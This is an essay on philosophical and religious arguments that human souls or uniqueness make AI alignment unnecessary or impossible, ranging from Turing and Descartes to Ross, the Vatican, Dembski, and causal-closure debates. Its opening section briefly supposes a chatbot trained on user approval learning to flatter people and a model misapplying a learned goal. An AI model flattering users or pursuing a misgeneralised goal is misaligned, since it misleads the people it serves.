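# Arguments from the soul and from human uniqueness against AI alignment, and the replies to them

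## What the arguments claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably act on the goals and values that its makers or users intend. Some people think this work is pointless because they believe human minds have something that no machine can have. They disagree about what it is, but the usual candidates are an immortal soul, consciousness, mathematical insight and a living body. People who argue from human uniqueness pick out such a feature and claim that intelligence or values depend on it and that machines can never have it.

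The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment in its glossary as the tendency of an AI system to apply its abilities in ways that fit what humans intend, value or accept as norms. The humans in question may be the developer, the user, a community or society as a whole. Alignment is difficult because developers train a modern AI model, adjusting the numbers inside it over many examples until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The score can be a poor measure of what the developers wanted. For example, a company that rewards a chatbot for answers that users like may end up with a chatbot that flatters them. The model can also learn a goal that fits the training examples but apply it wrongly in new situations.

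Alignment matters for any AI system, but the dispute over human uniqueness is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described AGI as hypothetical. They contrasted it with narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure AGI, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory, mathematics and visual processing, using tests adapted from those that psychologists use on people. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27 per cent. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent, with zero for storing long-term memories. Developers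 have since released stronger models, so the list of abilities matters more here than the scores. The list includes neither consciousness nor a soul. It also deliberately leaves out bodily skill, and someone who thinks that intelligence depends on having a body will object to that. Under this definition, as under the one in the safety report, whether a system is an AGI depends on what it can get done.

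### The common form

Most arguments from human uniqueness share a skeleton:

1. Humans have a certain feature.
2. Nothing can be generally intelligent, or hold human values, without that feature.
3. No machine can have it.

It follows that no machine can be generally intelligent, or that no machine can hold human values, depending on which half of premise 2 the speaker chose. This step does not use premise 1, but premise 2 would be false without it. Humans plainly are intelligent and hold human values, so if they lacked the feature, it could not be a requirement for either.

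People who make these arguments draw one of two conclusions about alignment. Some say that machine intelligence will never arrive, so alignment is unnecessary. Others grant that very capable machines may arrive but say they can never hold human values, so alignment is impossible.

Two people can agree that no machine can have a soul and still draw different conclusions about AI alignment, because they disagree about what the soul does. Suppose one member of a congregation believes that the soul does the thinking. She expects computers to remain useful tools and sees no reason for anyone to fund alignment research. Her friend in the same congregation believes that reasoning is only calculation, which a machine can do as well as a person, but that conscience comes from the soul. He expects machines that outthink people and care about nobody, doubts that any amount of training will change that,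 and would like the laboratories to stop.

The two conclusions also fit together badly, because if machine intelligence never arrives, there will be no highly capable machine whose values could go wrong. Someone who argues first that computers will never think and then that thinking computers will never be good has switched from one half of premise 2 to the other, and each half needs its own defence.

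### Capability, understanding, consciousness, conscience and soul

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from words with similar everyday meanings, such as capability and understanding. Capability is what a system can get done, whatever goes on inside it. Nobody seriously disputes that a chess program that beats the world champion is capable at chess. Understanding is a grasp of what something means or why it is so. People do dispute whether the program understands why a knight belongs near the centre of the board or only searches through positions faster than a person could.

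A system is conscious if it has experiences, meaning there is something it is like to be that system. A chess program presumably feels nothing when it wins. Conscience is a person's sense of right and wrong, which moves the person to act and causes guilt when ignored. A chess program has no conscience, and it plays the same way even if winning will upset its opponent. Many traditions describe the soul as a non-material principle that thinks, chooses or gives life, though they differ on how it relates to the body.

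People easily slip from a claim about one of these to a claim about another. For example, someone might argue that a chess program feels nothing, so it does not really understand the game, so it is not really playing, and so nobody need worry about being outplayed by a machine. The first claim is very likely true, but the conclusion is false, because chess programs do beat people. The subject has changed from experience to capability, and the word "really" hides the change. People make the same slip in the other direction when they reason that a program which plays so beautifully must understand the game, and so must be aware of it. Both inferences need an extra premise connecting what a system does with what, if anything, it experiences. For the sceptic that is premise 2, which needs its own argument.

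In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) remarked that people who say a machine will never do some particular thing are often making a disguised point about consciousness. He wrote that describing a method the machine could use does not impress them, because any mechanical method strikes them as "rather base". Later surveys try to separate objections about behaviour from objections about consciousness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* has separate headings for arguments from behavioural disabilities and arguments from subjective disabilities. The distinction is useful, but it is not always obvious where an objection belongs. The encyclopedia lists the objection that machines lack feelings under behaviour, presumably because a lack of feeling might show in what a machine does.

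### Four views of mind and body

How plausible the premises look depends a good deal on what one takes a mind to be. Four positions come up again and again.

Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, either is physical or depends wholly on what is physical. If two people were physically identical and in identical surroundings, a physicalist would expect them to have the same thoughts and feelings. On this view, whatever allows humans to think must be some arrangement of matter, but physicalism does not by itself show that a digital computer could have the right arrangement.

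Substance dualism is the view that mind and body are different kinds of thing that interact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes substance dualists as holding that thinking belongs to a non-material substance, which exists separately and somehow combines with a body to make a person. On this view, building a body, however intricate, would not guarantee a mind.

Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas held a different view of the soul, called hylomorphism. In this view, the soul is the form of the body, the organisation that makes it a living thing of its kind, and the two make one being. Aristotle compared body and soul to a piece of wax and its shape. In this view, plants and animals also have souls, and the soul is not an invisible part that engineers could add to a computer. Aquinas added that the human soul, unlike an animal's, can outlast its body.

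Functionalism is the view that something is a mental state because of what it does. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state typically results from injury and leads to wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. The material does not matter, much as a clock can keep time with a pendulum or a quartz crystal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if functionalists are right, there is some reason to treat whether a digital computer could have a mind as an empirical question.

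Many physicalists are functionalists, but neither view requires the other. A physicalist may think that only living tissue can do what a brain does, and a functionalist could allow for minds made from something non-physical, provided that it played the same role. A sceptic about AI therefore need not believe in a soul. A physicalist who thinks that biology is essential will agree with a dualist that computers cannot think, but for reasons the dualist would reject.

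### Turing's nine objections

Turing's paper is also one of the earliest catalogues of arguments against thinking machines. He found the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and put a game in its place. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected computers to become good at this imitation game, and before giving his own reasons he went through nine objections:

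1. The theological objection: thinking is the work of an immortal soul, and God gives souls to men and women but not to animals or machines.
2. The "heads in the sand" objection: thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so let us hope that they are impossible.
3. The mathematical objection: results in logic, of which Kurt Gödel's theorem is the best known, set limits on what any given machine can answer, and the human intellect supposedly escapes them.
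4. The argument from consciousness: a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote its sonnets out of thoughts and emotions that it felt.
5. Arguments from various disabilities: machines may do many things, but no machine will ever do X.
6. Lady Lovelace's objection, from Ada Lovelace's remark of 1842 about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer: a machine does only what people know how to order it to do, and originates nothing.
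7. The argument from continuity in the nervous system: nerve impulses vary smoothly while a digital computer moves in separate steps, so the computer cannot mimic the nerves.
8. The argument from informality of behaviour: no set of rules tells a person what to do in every situation, whereas machines run on rules, so people are not machines.
9. The argument from extrasensory perception: a telepath could guess hidden cards better than chance would allow, and the computer, which could not, would give itself away.

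Turing took telepathy seriously and thought the last of these arguments quite strong. The evidence he relied on has not held up, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there is no statistical support for telepathy today.

Most of the nine objections fit the common form with little change. The human feature is the soul, feeling, mathematical insight, originality, a smoothly varying nervous system or telepathy. The "heads in the sand" objection does not fit, because it expresses a fear and gives no reason why machines could not think. Turing suspected that the wish behind it, to see humans as necessarily superior, also explained much of the theological objection's popularity. He suggested that people who felt this way needed consolation more than refutation.

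The disabilities Turing collected are of several kinds. Learning from experience and using words properly are capabilities, and a machine that could do neither would not be an AGI. Being kind and telling right from wrong concern values. Enjoying strawberries and cream seems to be a matter of subjective experience. Turing's opponents were denying that machines could think, and he did not discuss alignment, but his list could supply premises both for an argument that alignment is unnecessary and for an argument that it is impossible.

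Only the theological objection requires belief in a soul. The others appeal to logic, physiology or everyday experience with machines, and some sceptics today argue in similar ways. For instance, Landgrebe and Smith (2021) start from thermodynamics and mathematics in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*. Their later book treats human intelligence as a capability of the brain and central nervous system, according to the University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe*.

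### Where a reply can go

An argument of the common form can fail in several places. A critic may deny that humans have the feature, as Turing did in his short answer to the mathematical objection. He said that logicians had shown that machines have limits, but nobody had shown that the human intellect is free of them. A critic may also grant that humans have the feature but deny that intelligence or values require it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies this way to the objection that machines cannot enjoy strawberries, asking why an intelligent creature from another part of the universe would have to enjoy the things that humans enjoy. Or a critic may say that a machine could have the feature too, as Turing did when he replied to the theologians that an omnipotent God could give a machine a soul.

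The last step open to challenge is the one from the premises to the conclusion about alignment. Even if no machine will ever be generally intelligent, alignment is needless only if nothing short of general intelligence needs aligning, and the flattering chatbot is already a reason to doubt that. Even if no machine can ever hold human values, alignment is impossible only if a system must hold values to act on them reliably. The definition of alignment covers only how the system acts. A sceptic may have good answers to both points, but the three premises do not supply them.

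A successful reply at any of these points defeats only one argument about one feature. Someone who shows that thinking needs no soul has not answered the argument from Gödel's theorem, and answering all nine of the objections Turing considered would not show that AGI is coming or that anyone knows how to align it. After replying to the nine, Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his own view.

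## The soul as the source of thought

If thinking is the work of a soul and machines have no souls, machines cannot think. Defenders of this argument hold different views of what the soul does, so their versions have different implications for AI. Some versions imply that machines will fail at particular tasks, which anyone can check. Others are compatible with a machine that beats every human at everything we can measure. It therefore helps to ask of each version what a machine would be unable to do if that version were true.

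### Descartes's two tests

The French philosopher René Descartes, in *A Discourse on Method* (1637), treated the human body as a machine made by God. He thought nobody could tell an ape from a machine built exactly like one. But he thought there would be two ways to tell that a machine that looked like a person was not a real person.

Descartes's first test for telling a machine from a human was speech. He could imagine a machine that asks what you want when you touch it in one place and cries out in pain when you touch it in another. He did not believe that any machine could reply fittingly to whatever people said in its presence, which he thought even the dullest human could do. His second test was action. He thought a machine might do many things better than people, as a clock keeps better time, but would fail at others, and these failures would show that it acted only from the arrangement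 of its parts and not from knowledge.

The reasoning behind both tests is roughly this:

1. Reason is a "universal instrument" that people can use in any situation.
2. A machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular action.
3. No machine could contain enough arrangements to deal with everything that happens in life.
4. So no machine can do what reason does.

Descartes concluded that the rational soul could not come from matter and that God must create it specially. He also applied the tests to animals, noting that parrots pronounce words without showing that they understand them, while people born deaf and mute invent signs to make themselves understood. He took this as proof that animals have no reason at all.

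Descartes called step 3 "morally impossible", which in his time meant impossible for practical purposes. He was estimating how much anyone could build into a machine, and his estimate was good for clockwork. Step 2 is the weak point, because a programmable computer does not need new parts for each new job. Turing remarked that even Babbage's Analytical Engine, given enough storage and speed, could have mimicked any other digital machine. Programmers also no longer need to foresee each situation. A large language model is trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and nobody writes its replies in advance.

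Chatbots now usually give fitting replies to odd questions, so machines have passed the first test as Descartes stated it. The second is more open, because "all the occurrences of life" include fixing a leaking pipe and calming a toddler. A defender of Descartes could say that the chatbot's replies only seem to come from understanding. The defender may be right, but Descartes offered the tests as a way to tell from the outside whether something understands, and the conversation test no longer does that.

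### Ross's argument from addition

Thomists, the followers of Thomas Aquinas, argue that grasping a universal such as triangularity cannot be the act of a bodily organ. A person can think about triangles in general, but Thomists hold that anything in a bodily organ is particular, just as every drawn triangle has a particular size. This argument does not depend on machines being bad at anything. One reply is that a particular thing can stand for something general. The printed word "triangle" is a particular patch of ink, yet it applies to all triangles.

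The American philosopher James Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, gave the argument a form that this reply does not settle. He started from the kind of operation a thinker carries out, such as adding or squaring a number. His argument has two premises:

1. Some human thinking has one definite form. When people add, they are adding, and not following some other rule that happens to have given the same answers so far.
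2. No physical process has one definite form in this sense. It always fits several incompatible functions equally well.

It follows that some human thinking is not entirely physical. Here, a function is a rule that gives an output for every input, as addition does for every pair of numbers.

To support premise 2, Ross borrowed an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who had invented a function called "quus". With ⊕ as its symbol, the definition is:

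- x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Suppose a pocket calculator has only ever worked on numbers below 57. Given 20 and 30, it shows 50, which is right for both plus and quus. The two functions differ for 68 and 57, where plus gives 125 and quus gives 5, but nobody has entered those numbers. Everything the calculator has done so far fits both functions. An answer of 125 would rule out this version of quus, but other versions differ from addition only at larger numbers. Ross described one that differs only after the likely lifetime of the universe, so no amount of testing could rule it out.

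Ross thought that examining a calculator's circuits, however closely, would not settle which function it computes. A simple adding circuit with eight binary digits can show only the numbers from 0 to 255. Given 200 and 100, it shows 44, because it starts again from zero after 255. Two engineers who agree about every wire may still disagree about whether the circuit adds and has made an overflow error, or has correctly computed a different function that wraps around at 256. If one description is better, that seems to be because of what people built the circuit for.

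Kripke had also argued that no fact about a person settles whether she has meant plus or quus all along. Ross accepted the point for machines but rejected it for people. He reasoned that a process that fits incompatible functions equally well does not carry out any of them. In his words, a machine adds "the way puppets walk". He concluded that because people really do add, there must be more to them than physical processes.

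Ross extended this argument to functionalism. Addition cannot be the turning of gears, because an electronic calculator adds without them. A functionalist will say that addition is a pattern that mechanical and electronic calculators share. But Ross held that the physical states of each machine fit several incompatible patterns, and that nothing physical determines which one is right.

### Replies to Ross

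Some critics deny premise 1, saying that people only approximate addition, much as a carpenter only approximates a perfect rectangle. People make mistakes, and nobody could add two numbers that take longer than a lifetime to read. Ross answered that someone who adds badly is still adding, which is different from guessing. He also thought that the denial was self-defeating. To say that humans only simulate addition, a critic must have a definite idea of what addition is, and that idea is already a thought with one definite form. Valid arguments also depend on having a definite form. An argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q" is valid because nothing of that form leads from truths to a falsehood. If human thinking never had a definite form, no human argument would be valid, including any argument against Ross.

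This is a good answer to someone who thinks that people never mean anything definite. But a more moderate critic can agree that people mean addition and say that physical facts make this true. Those facts could include not only a person's past answers but also how she learned arithmetic, which corrections she accepts and what she uses sums for. Biologists say that the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping kept our ancestors alive. If history can determine the function of a heart, perhaps it can also help determine which rule a person is following when she adds.

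Ross would not have accepted this. He claimed that the history of the whole cosmos is compatible with opposed descriptions, and that the problem concerns what is the case as well as what anyone can find out. A critic can reply that a contrived description may fit the facts and still be worse than the ordinary one. Philosophers disagree about whether nature itself favours some descriptions over others, and premise 2 depends on Ross's view that it does not.

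Ross's own view also faces a difficulty, because a single act of adding has to settle the right answer to infinitely many sums the person will never do. If it is puzzling how a brain state could do this, it is not obvious why it would be less puzzling for a state of an immaterial intellect to do so. Kripke considered the suggestion that meaning addition by "plus" is a unique kind of mental state, and thought it left the matter mysterious. Ross could fairly reply that we know we add, whether or not we can explain how, but a physicalist can say the same.

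None of this refutes Ross, and his argument still has defenders. The philosopher Edward Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, answers objections drawn from Peter Dillard, Robert Pasnau, Brian Leftow and Paul Churchland. As a Thomist, Feser holds that the intellect has no organ of its own but, unlike Descartes, he thinks it needs sensation and imagination, which are bodily. Feser (2017) compares death to a "full body amputation", after which the intellect survives but can do little by itself. He would therefore expect a blow to the head to disturb a person's thinking.

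If Ross is right, a machine cannot add, and perhaps cannot think at all, since he believed that every thought has a definite form, as addition does. But he allowed that machines get the results people get, "perhaps even more reliably than we do". He compared them to a flight simulator, which trains pilots although nobody leaves the ground. Similarly, a machine that only simulated chemistry research could still give its owners the formula for a working drug or a nerve agent. Ross's argument doesn't limit what machines can do, so it gives no reason to think that alignment is unnecessary.

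### The theological objection

The argument that Turing called the theological objection is much shorter than Ross's:

1. Thinking is a function of the immortal soul.
2. Among animals and machines, only human beings have such a soul, because God has given it to nothing else.
3. So no animal or machine can think.

Turing rejected all of this, but he tried to answer it in theological terms. He said the argument restricts God's power. Most theologians agree that God cannot make one equal to two, but Turing thought God could surely give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit. We might expect him to do so only if the elephant also had a suitably improved brain. Turing thought the same of machines, though he admitted that people find this harder to accept. He argued that engineers who built a thinking machine would no more usurp God's power than parents do when they have children. In both cases, people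 would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

The reply challenges the conclusion that no machine can think. If God is free to give a machine a soul, then a thinking machine is possible. The reply does not refute the weaker claim that no machine does think, because God has not given souls to any. A believer may say that scripture or tradition supports this claim and that engineering cannot disprove it, but she must then accept that a laboratory could not tell from a machine's circuits whether it had a soul.

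A Thomist has another answer, which starts from Turing's concession that God cannot do what is contradictory. If the soul is the form of a living human body, the idea of putting one into a computer may make no sense. God could turn the computer into a living creature, but it would no longer be a computer. This answer depends on the Thomist account of the soul. A substance dualist, for whom the soul is a separate thing that God joins to a body, has less reason to rule out other kinds of body.

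Turing called his reply "mere speculation" and said that theological arguments did not impress him much. He noted that people in Galileo's time had quoted the Bible against the idea that the Earth moves. In *God, souls, and Turing* (2010), the cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord defends the theological objection and thinks Turing and later writers dismissed it too easily.

According to the theological objection, the only thing a soulless machine could not do is think. The objection implies that the machine will lose at chess or write bad letters only if someone adds that these things require thinking. Turing seems to have noticed this, since he remarked that people who hold the objection would probably not be interested in any criteria for deciding whether a machine thinks.

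### What the Catholic Church teaches

*Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), by two Vatican departments, compares artificial intelligence with human intelligence. It acknowledges that AI produces text and images with a speed and skill that often match or surpass people's, and that it finds solutions its programmers did not foresee. It also accepts that AI can supersede human abilities in some specialised fields, such as image recognition and medical diagnosis. It mentions that some researchers hope for AGI and superintelligence while others fear them, and it does not call either impossible.

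The Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova* states in paragraph 12 that AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". It explains this by distinguishing two senses of "intelligence". AI researchers call a system intelligent if it produces the right responses, no matter how it does so. In a human being, intelligence belongs to the whole person. Following Aquinas, the note describes two sides of human intelligence, *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, and *ratio*, the reasoning that moves step by step to a judgement. It also says that body and soul form a single nature and that the human spirit does not normally know anything without the body, a view much closer to Feser's than to Descartes's.

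*Antiqua et Nova* says in paragraphs 30 to 32 that AI remains within a logical and mathematical framework that brings "inherent limitations". It contrasts AI, which lacks a physical body and learns from recorded data, with people, who learn by growing up in a body, among other people. A chatbot has no body but a robot does, though a Thomist would point out that a robot's body is not alive. The document also says that AI cannot "currently" replicate things such as moral discernment and authentic relationships, which leaves it unclear whether the barrier is meant to be permanent.

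Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he signed on 15 May 2026. An encyclical is a formal papal letter and carries more authority than a note from Vatican departments. In paragraphs 97 to 99, Leo similarly grants that AI can surpass people at many tasks but denies that it understands.

If this teaching is right, a machine cannot grasp a truth the way a person does, and it may never be a real friend or have a moral sense of its own. It could still design a bridge, run a company's accounts or find the weak points in a power grid. The two documents therefore give a Catholic who accepts both no reason to expect that AI will stay weak.

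### Menuge's five powers

Some Christian writers go further than the Vatican and name mental powers they think no physical system could have. Angus Menuge (2025), in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, lists five: insight into why something is true, awareness of where one's own instructions are leading, free will, knowledge of necessary truths, and a kind of creativity that does more than recombine old material. Menuge, a philosopher at Concordia University Wisconsin, leans towards a form of substance dualism but says his arguments do not depend on it. He accepts that language models produce output that an unaided human would need intelligence to produce.

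Menuge's argument about insight concerns the same rule of logic that Ross used. A language model can learn the rule from good examples. But if its developers had trained it on bad reasoning, it would have learned a fallacy the same way, so Menuge thinks it is right only by accident, like a stopped clock at the right moment. He adds that retraining could make the model drop the rule, while a student who has followed the proof would keep it even after months of hearing bad arguments.

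The comparison is not quite fair, because retraining changes the model's weights, which is more like altering the student's brain than arguing with her. A closer parallel would be to give a trained model fallacious arguments in conversation and see whether it accepts them. Children brought up on bad reasoning often adopt it too. Menuge could answer that a person can come to see the mistake for herself, and the dispute would then be about whether a machine could do the same.

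To illustrate the second power, Menuge describes a colleague's book whose index has the entries "Infinite loop: see vicious circle" and "Vicious circle: see infinite loop". A reader soon sees the joke and stops, but a program stuck in such a loop continues until something outside it intervenes. Programmers can add a second program that watches for loops. Menuge grants that this sometimes works but says the result is a different machine, whereas people, in his view, notice the loop without an added part. He concedes that people cannot always tell either, and gives the American tax code as an example. A computer with a good monitoring program will therefore also get out of many loops, and the remaining disagreement is about whether the machine that escapes is the one that was stuck.

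Menuge makes similar arguments about free will and necessary truths. He says that a machine only ever passes on the effects of earlier causes, and that a system which learns from examples can at most find a rule probable, never see that it must hold. Even if both claims are true, a machine could still refuse a request or produce a correct proof, so we can't infer from either claim which tasks it would fail at.

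Menuge's argument about creativity is different because it makes a testable prediction. He expects that an AI system given only what it could take in from the physical world, without human stories, would never invent a coherent imaginary world of its own. The prediction is risky, and to his credit he calls it a conjecture. Some of his examples of human creativity support his case less than he thinks. He credits Leonardo da Vinci with a leap beyond all precedent for designing a flying machine, but he explains the leap by saying that Leonardo knew of flying creatures and machines. That sounds like combining two familiar ideas, which Menuge agrees that AI can do. Einstein's curved space-time is a better example, since Einstein had to give up an assumption that the older physics took for granted.

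### Dembski's claim that AGI is unattainable

William Dembski, an American mathematician and philosopher known for defending intelligent design, makes a stronger claim than the writers discussed so far. In *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, he calls AGI "inherently unattainable" and compares belief in it to the worship of idols. If he is right, machines will never match the full range of human abilities, and those who worry about aligning an AGI are worrying about something that cannot exist.

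Dembski revives Descartes's second test, though his own translation omits the word "morally" and so turns an estimate of what is practical into a claim of outright impossibility. Chess programs play only chess, and Dembski thinks that combining several such programs would bring us no closer to a general learner. He wrote when GPT-4 was the leading language model, and he counted even fluent use of language as one more special domain. He also argues from the amount of data machines need. A child who heard 200 words a minute without a break would have heard about a billion by the age of ten, while he puts the training data of GPT-4 at hundreds of billions of words or more. This is good evidence that people and machines learn differently, but it does not show that a learner that needs more data cannot reach human ability.

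Dembski's most distinctive argument is what he calls the oracle problem. In computer science, an oracle is an outside source of answers that a program can consult. Dembski says that AI systems depend on humans as their oracles and decay without them. He cites a study of model collapse, in which models trained on text written by other models lose the rarer parts of the original material and get worse with each round. Menuge uses the same line of research and mentions a model that ended up repeating the word "jackrabbits". Dembski thinks humans avoid this decline because they may receive inspiration from outside the physical world, as a radio receives a broadcast.

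His own essay contains a counterexample: AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing millions of games against itself. He says that it improved without continuing human help, but he plays this down because board games have clear rules and winners. That suggests, however, that a learner needs some reliable check on its attempts, which need not come from people. A computer can verify a mathematical proof, and a laboratory test can show whether a material conducts electricity. His worry has more force for messier matters, such as running a school well, where success is harder to check.

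Dembski also argues that a neural network cannot output anything fundamentally new because everything it produces lies in a mathematical space with a fixed number of dimensions. Digital photographs with a fixed number of pixels also lie in such a space, yet that space includes pictures of things nobody has seen.

Unlike Ross, Dembski makes a claim that events could refute. A machine that learned new jobs as readily as people do, from plumbing to composing, would show that he was wrong. However, he also predicts that people will use AI to fake the arrival of AGI, with humans secretly in control. Such fakes are possible, but if his supporters treated every impressive machine as a fake, nothing could count against his view. They would need to say in advance what a genuine case would look like.

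### Jewish, Islamic and Buddhist views

In the Babylonian Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b), the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him. The man does not answer, and Rabbi Zeira tells him to return to his dust. Targum Onkelos, an ancient Aramaic translation of the Torah, also links the soul to speech. It renders the "living soul" that Adam becomes in Genesis 2:7 as "a speaking spirit". As a test for a soul, the ability to speak is close to Descartes's first test, and a chatbot would seem to pass it.

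Later rabbis asked about the standing of a man created in this way. In the early eighteenth century, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi ruled that such a man could not count towards the ten people needed for communal prayer. Someone could apply the same ruling to a very capable machine without denying what the machine can do.

The Quran gives believers a reason to be cautious about claims that a being without a soul cannot do certain things. In verse 17:85, God tells Muhammad to answer a question about the spirit by saying that it belongs to the command of his Lord and that people have received only a little knowledge. Muslims have understood the verse in various ways, but it does not list what a being without a spirit cannot do. Turing is not a reliable guide to Muslim belief on this subject. In discussing the theological objection, he attributed to Muslims the view that women have no souls, although verse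 33:35 promises forgiveness and reward to believing men and women alike.

Buddhists usually reject the first premise of the argument, that humans have a soul. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, the monk Nagasena compares a person to a chariot. "Chariot" is only a convenient name for the wheels, axle, frame and other parts when they work together, and there is no chariot besides them or in any one of them. In the same way, he says, there is no permanent self behind a person's body, feelings and thoughts.

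Many Buddhists still reject physicalism, because they believe that each person's stream of consciousness continues from an earlier life and does not arise from matter. In *Gentle Bridges* (1992), a record of conversations with scientists, the Dalai Lama would not rule out that such a stream could one day enter a computer, if the computer became a suitable physical basis for it. This resembles Turing's suggestion about souls and mansions. On this view, a computer without such a stream would feel nothing, but it might still calculate and plan as well as a computer that had one.

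## Evidence that the brain does the thinking

When someone asks for the salt, air leaves her lungs, her vocal cords vibrate and her tongue moves. If an immaterial soul chose the words, it must have changed something physical, most likely in her brain. Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia raised this difficulty, which philosophers call the interaction problem, with Descartes in 1643. She asked how a soul that takes up no space could push on a body, and his answers did not satisfy her.

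The problem of how a nonphysical soul could move a physical body is awkward for substance dualism but does not refute it. Newton was right that the Sun pulls on the Earth across empty space, even though he could not explain how. A stronger objection is that physical causes already account for everything the body does, so a soul is not needed to explain any of it.

### The causal closure argument

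Applied to speech and other intelligent behaviour, the objection runs like this:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. This is causal closure.
2. Thoughts have physical effects, such as speech.
3. Those effects do not regularly have two separate causes, each sufficient without the other.
4. So the thoughts that produce intelligent behaviour are physical.

Ney (2022), in *Overdetermination and Causal Closure*, defends a version of this argument using a single pair of events. Suppose the woman at dinner decides to speak, and a moment later her tongue moves. By premise 1, the movement also has a physical cause at the time of the decision, presumably some activity in her brain. If the decision and the brain activity were separate, and each was enough to move her tongue, the movement would have two full causes. By premise 3, this does not regularly happen.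 The decision must therefore be the brain activity, or at least depend wholly on it.

Some events do have two full causes. When two soldiers in a firing squad hit the prisoner at the same moment, either bullet would have killed him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on physicalism accepts this exception but says it is hard to believe that such cases are widespread. It would be a remarkable coincidence if every word anyone spoke had two full causes.

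A dualist can instead reject premise 2 and say that the brain causes thoughts and feelings, but that these cause nothing. This view, called epiphenomenalism, implies that the pain of a toothache never makes anyone wince. Most people find that incredible, although according to the encyclopedia the matter is far from settled. Epiphenomenalism also can't support the claim that machines will fail at conversation because they lack souls, since it implies that the soul contributes nothing to human conversation either.

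Most of the dispute is therefore about premise 1. Garcia (2014), in *Closing in on Causal Closure*, argues that the premise must be stronger than it seems. He builds on an example from the philosopher E. J. Lowe, in which a brain event causes a non-physical pain and the pain causes a grimace. The brain event is then a sufficient physical cause of the grimace, even though a non-physical pain helped to bring it about. A machine that copied only the physical steps might never grimace. Ruling this out requires a bolder version of closure, in which the chain of causes contains no non-physical links and each link has its effects only through its physical properties, and this version needs correspondingly good evidence.

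### Is closure a finding or an assumption?

It's Only Theory's *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* (2011) summarises the British philosopher David Papineau's history of the evidence. He thinks that support for closure built up over centuries and became overwhelming only in the mid-twentieth century, when physicalism also became a dominant view among philosophers. Papineau relies on two arguments. The first is that forces which once looked special have turned out to be combinations of a few basic physical forces. Friction, for example, comes from the electrical forces between atoms. If this keeps happening, any mental force will probably turn out the same way. The second is that physiologists have studied living bodies in great detail and have found only physical forces.

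Garcia thinks both arguments are premature. The first assumes that a mental force would not itself be basic, which is what dualists dispute. In reply to the second, he says that physicists know little about deep space, but their laws are well enough established to apply there. He doubts that neuroscientists have any principles secure enough to extend to the parts of the brain that nobody understands.

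I think this understates the physiological evidence, because the brain consists of cells that biologists can study individually. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that predict the nerve impulse in a squid from how sodium and potassium move through the cell's membrane, and human nerve cells work on similar principles. But few dualists ever thought that a soul acts on squid nerves, and Garcia is right that nobody has traced all the causes of a human decision.

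Dualists also say that closure is a rule of method. A physiologist who cannot explain why a nerve cell fired will look for another physical cause and never consider a soul, so her failure to find souls proves little. This objection has some merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry concedes that physicalism so dominates intellectual life that people accept weaker arguments for it than they would accept against it. But scientists did not always follow the rule. Pitts (2020), in *Conservation of Energy*, quotes a draft in which Newton listed "the power of life and Will" among the principles that put new motion into the world. Leonhard Euler, perhaps the best physicist of the mid-eighteenth century, firmly believed that souls move bodies. Later scientists could also have appealed to mental forces, but they mostly stopped doing so.

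Justin Tiehen has made a related charge, that the closure argument is circular. If every event is physical, then every cause is physical, so a physicalist seems to get premise 1 from the conclusion. Ney replies that closure can also hold because of the way the laws of physics work, and that the evidence for it comes from physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. Someone could therefore accept closure before deciding on physicalism. This answers the charge of circularity, but it leaves open Garcia's question of whether the evidence extends to the brain.

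### Hempel's dilemma

The argument also needs a clear definition of "physical", and the philosopher Carl Hempel saw a problem with giving one. If "physical" means whatever today's physics describes, physicalism is false, because today's physics is incomplete. If it means whatever a finished physics will describe, physicalism is trivial, because nobody knows what a finished physics will include, and it might include minds.

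The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry replies that people understand many words they cannot define. Medieval scholars thought a thrown stone kept moving because of something inside it called impetus. They were wrong, but impetus is plainly a physical property, so people can recognise a physical property without consulting current physics.

In the dispute about machines, we can also avoid the problem by using a wording of closure that Garcia quotes from Papineau and David Spurrett: "All non-mental effects are due to non-mental causes". We can then ask whether a moving tongue ever needs a fundamentally mental cause, even if we don't know what physicists will discover next. But this wording doesn't rule out a vital force, which some biologists once thought all living things had, and which would be neither mental nor physical in the ordinary sense. A sceptic about AI could say that machines lack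 such a force, though she would have to revive a theory that biologists gave up.

### Energy conservation

Many physicalists also argue that a soul that moved matter would create energy, which would violate the conservation of energy. Leibniz used an early form of this argument in the 1690s, and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett reported that many regard the conflict as the "inescapable and fatal flaw" of dualism. The usual reply is that conservation holds only for closed systems, and a brain that a soul acts on is not closed.

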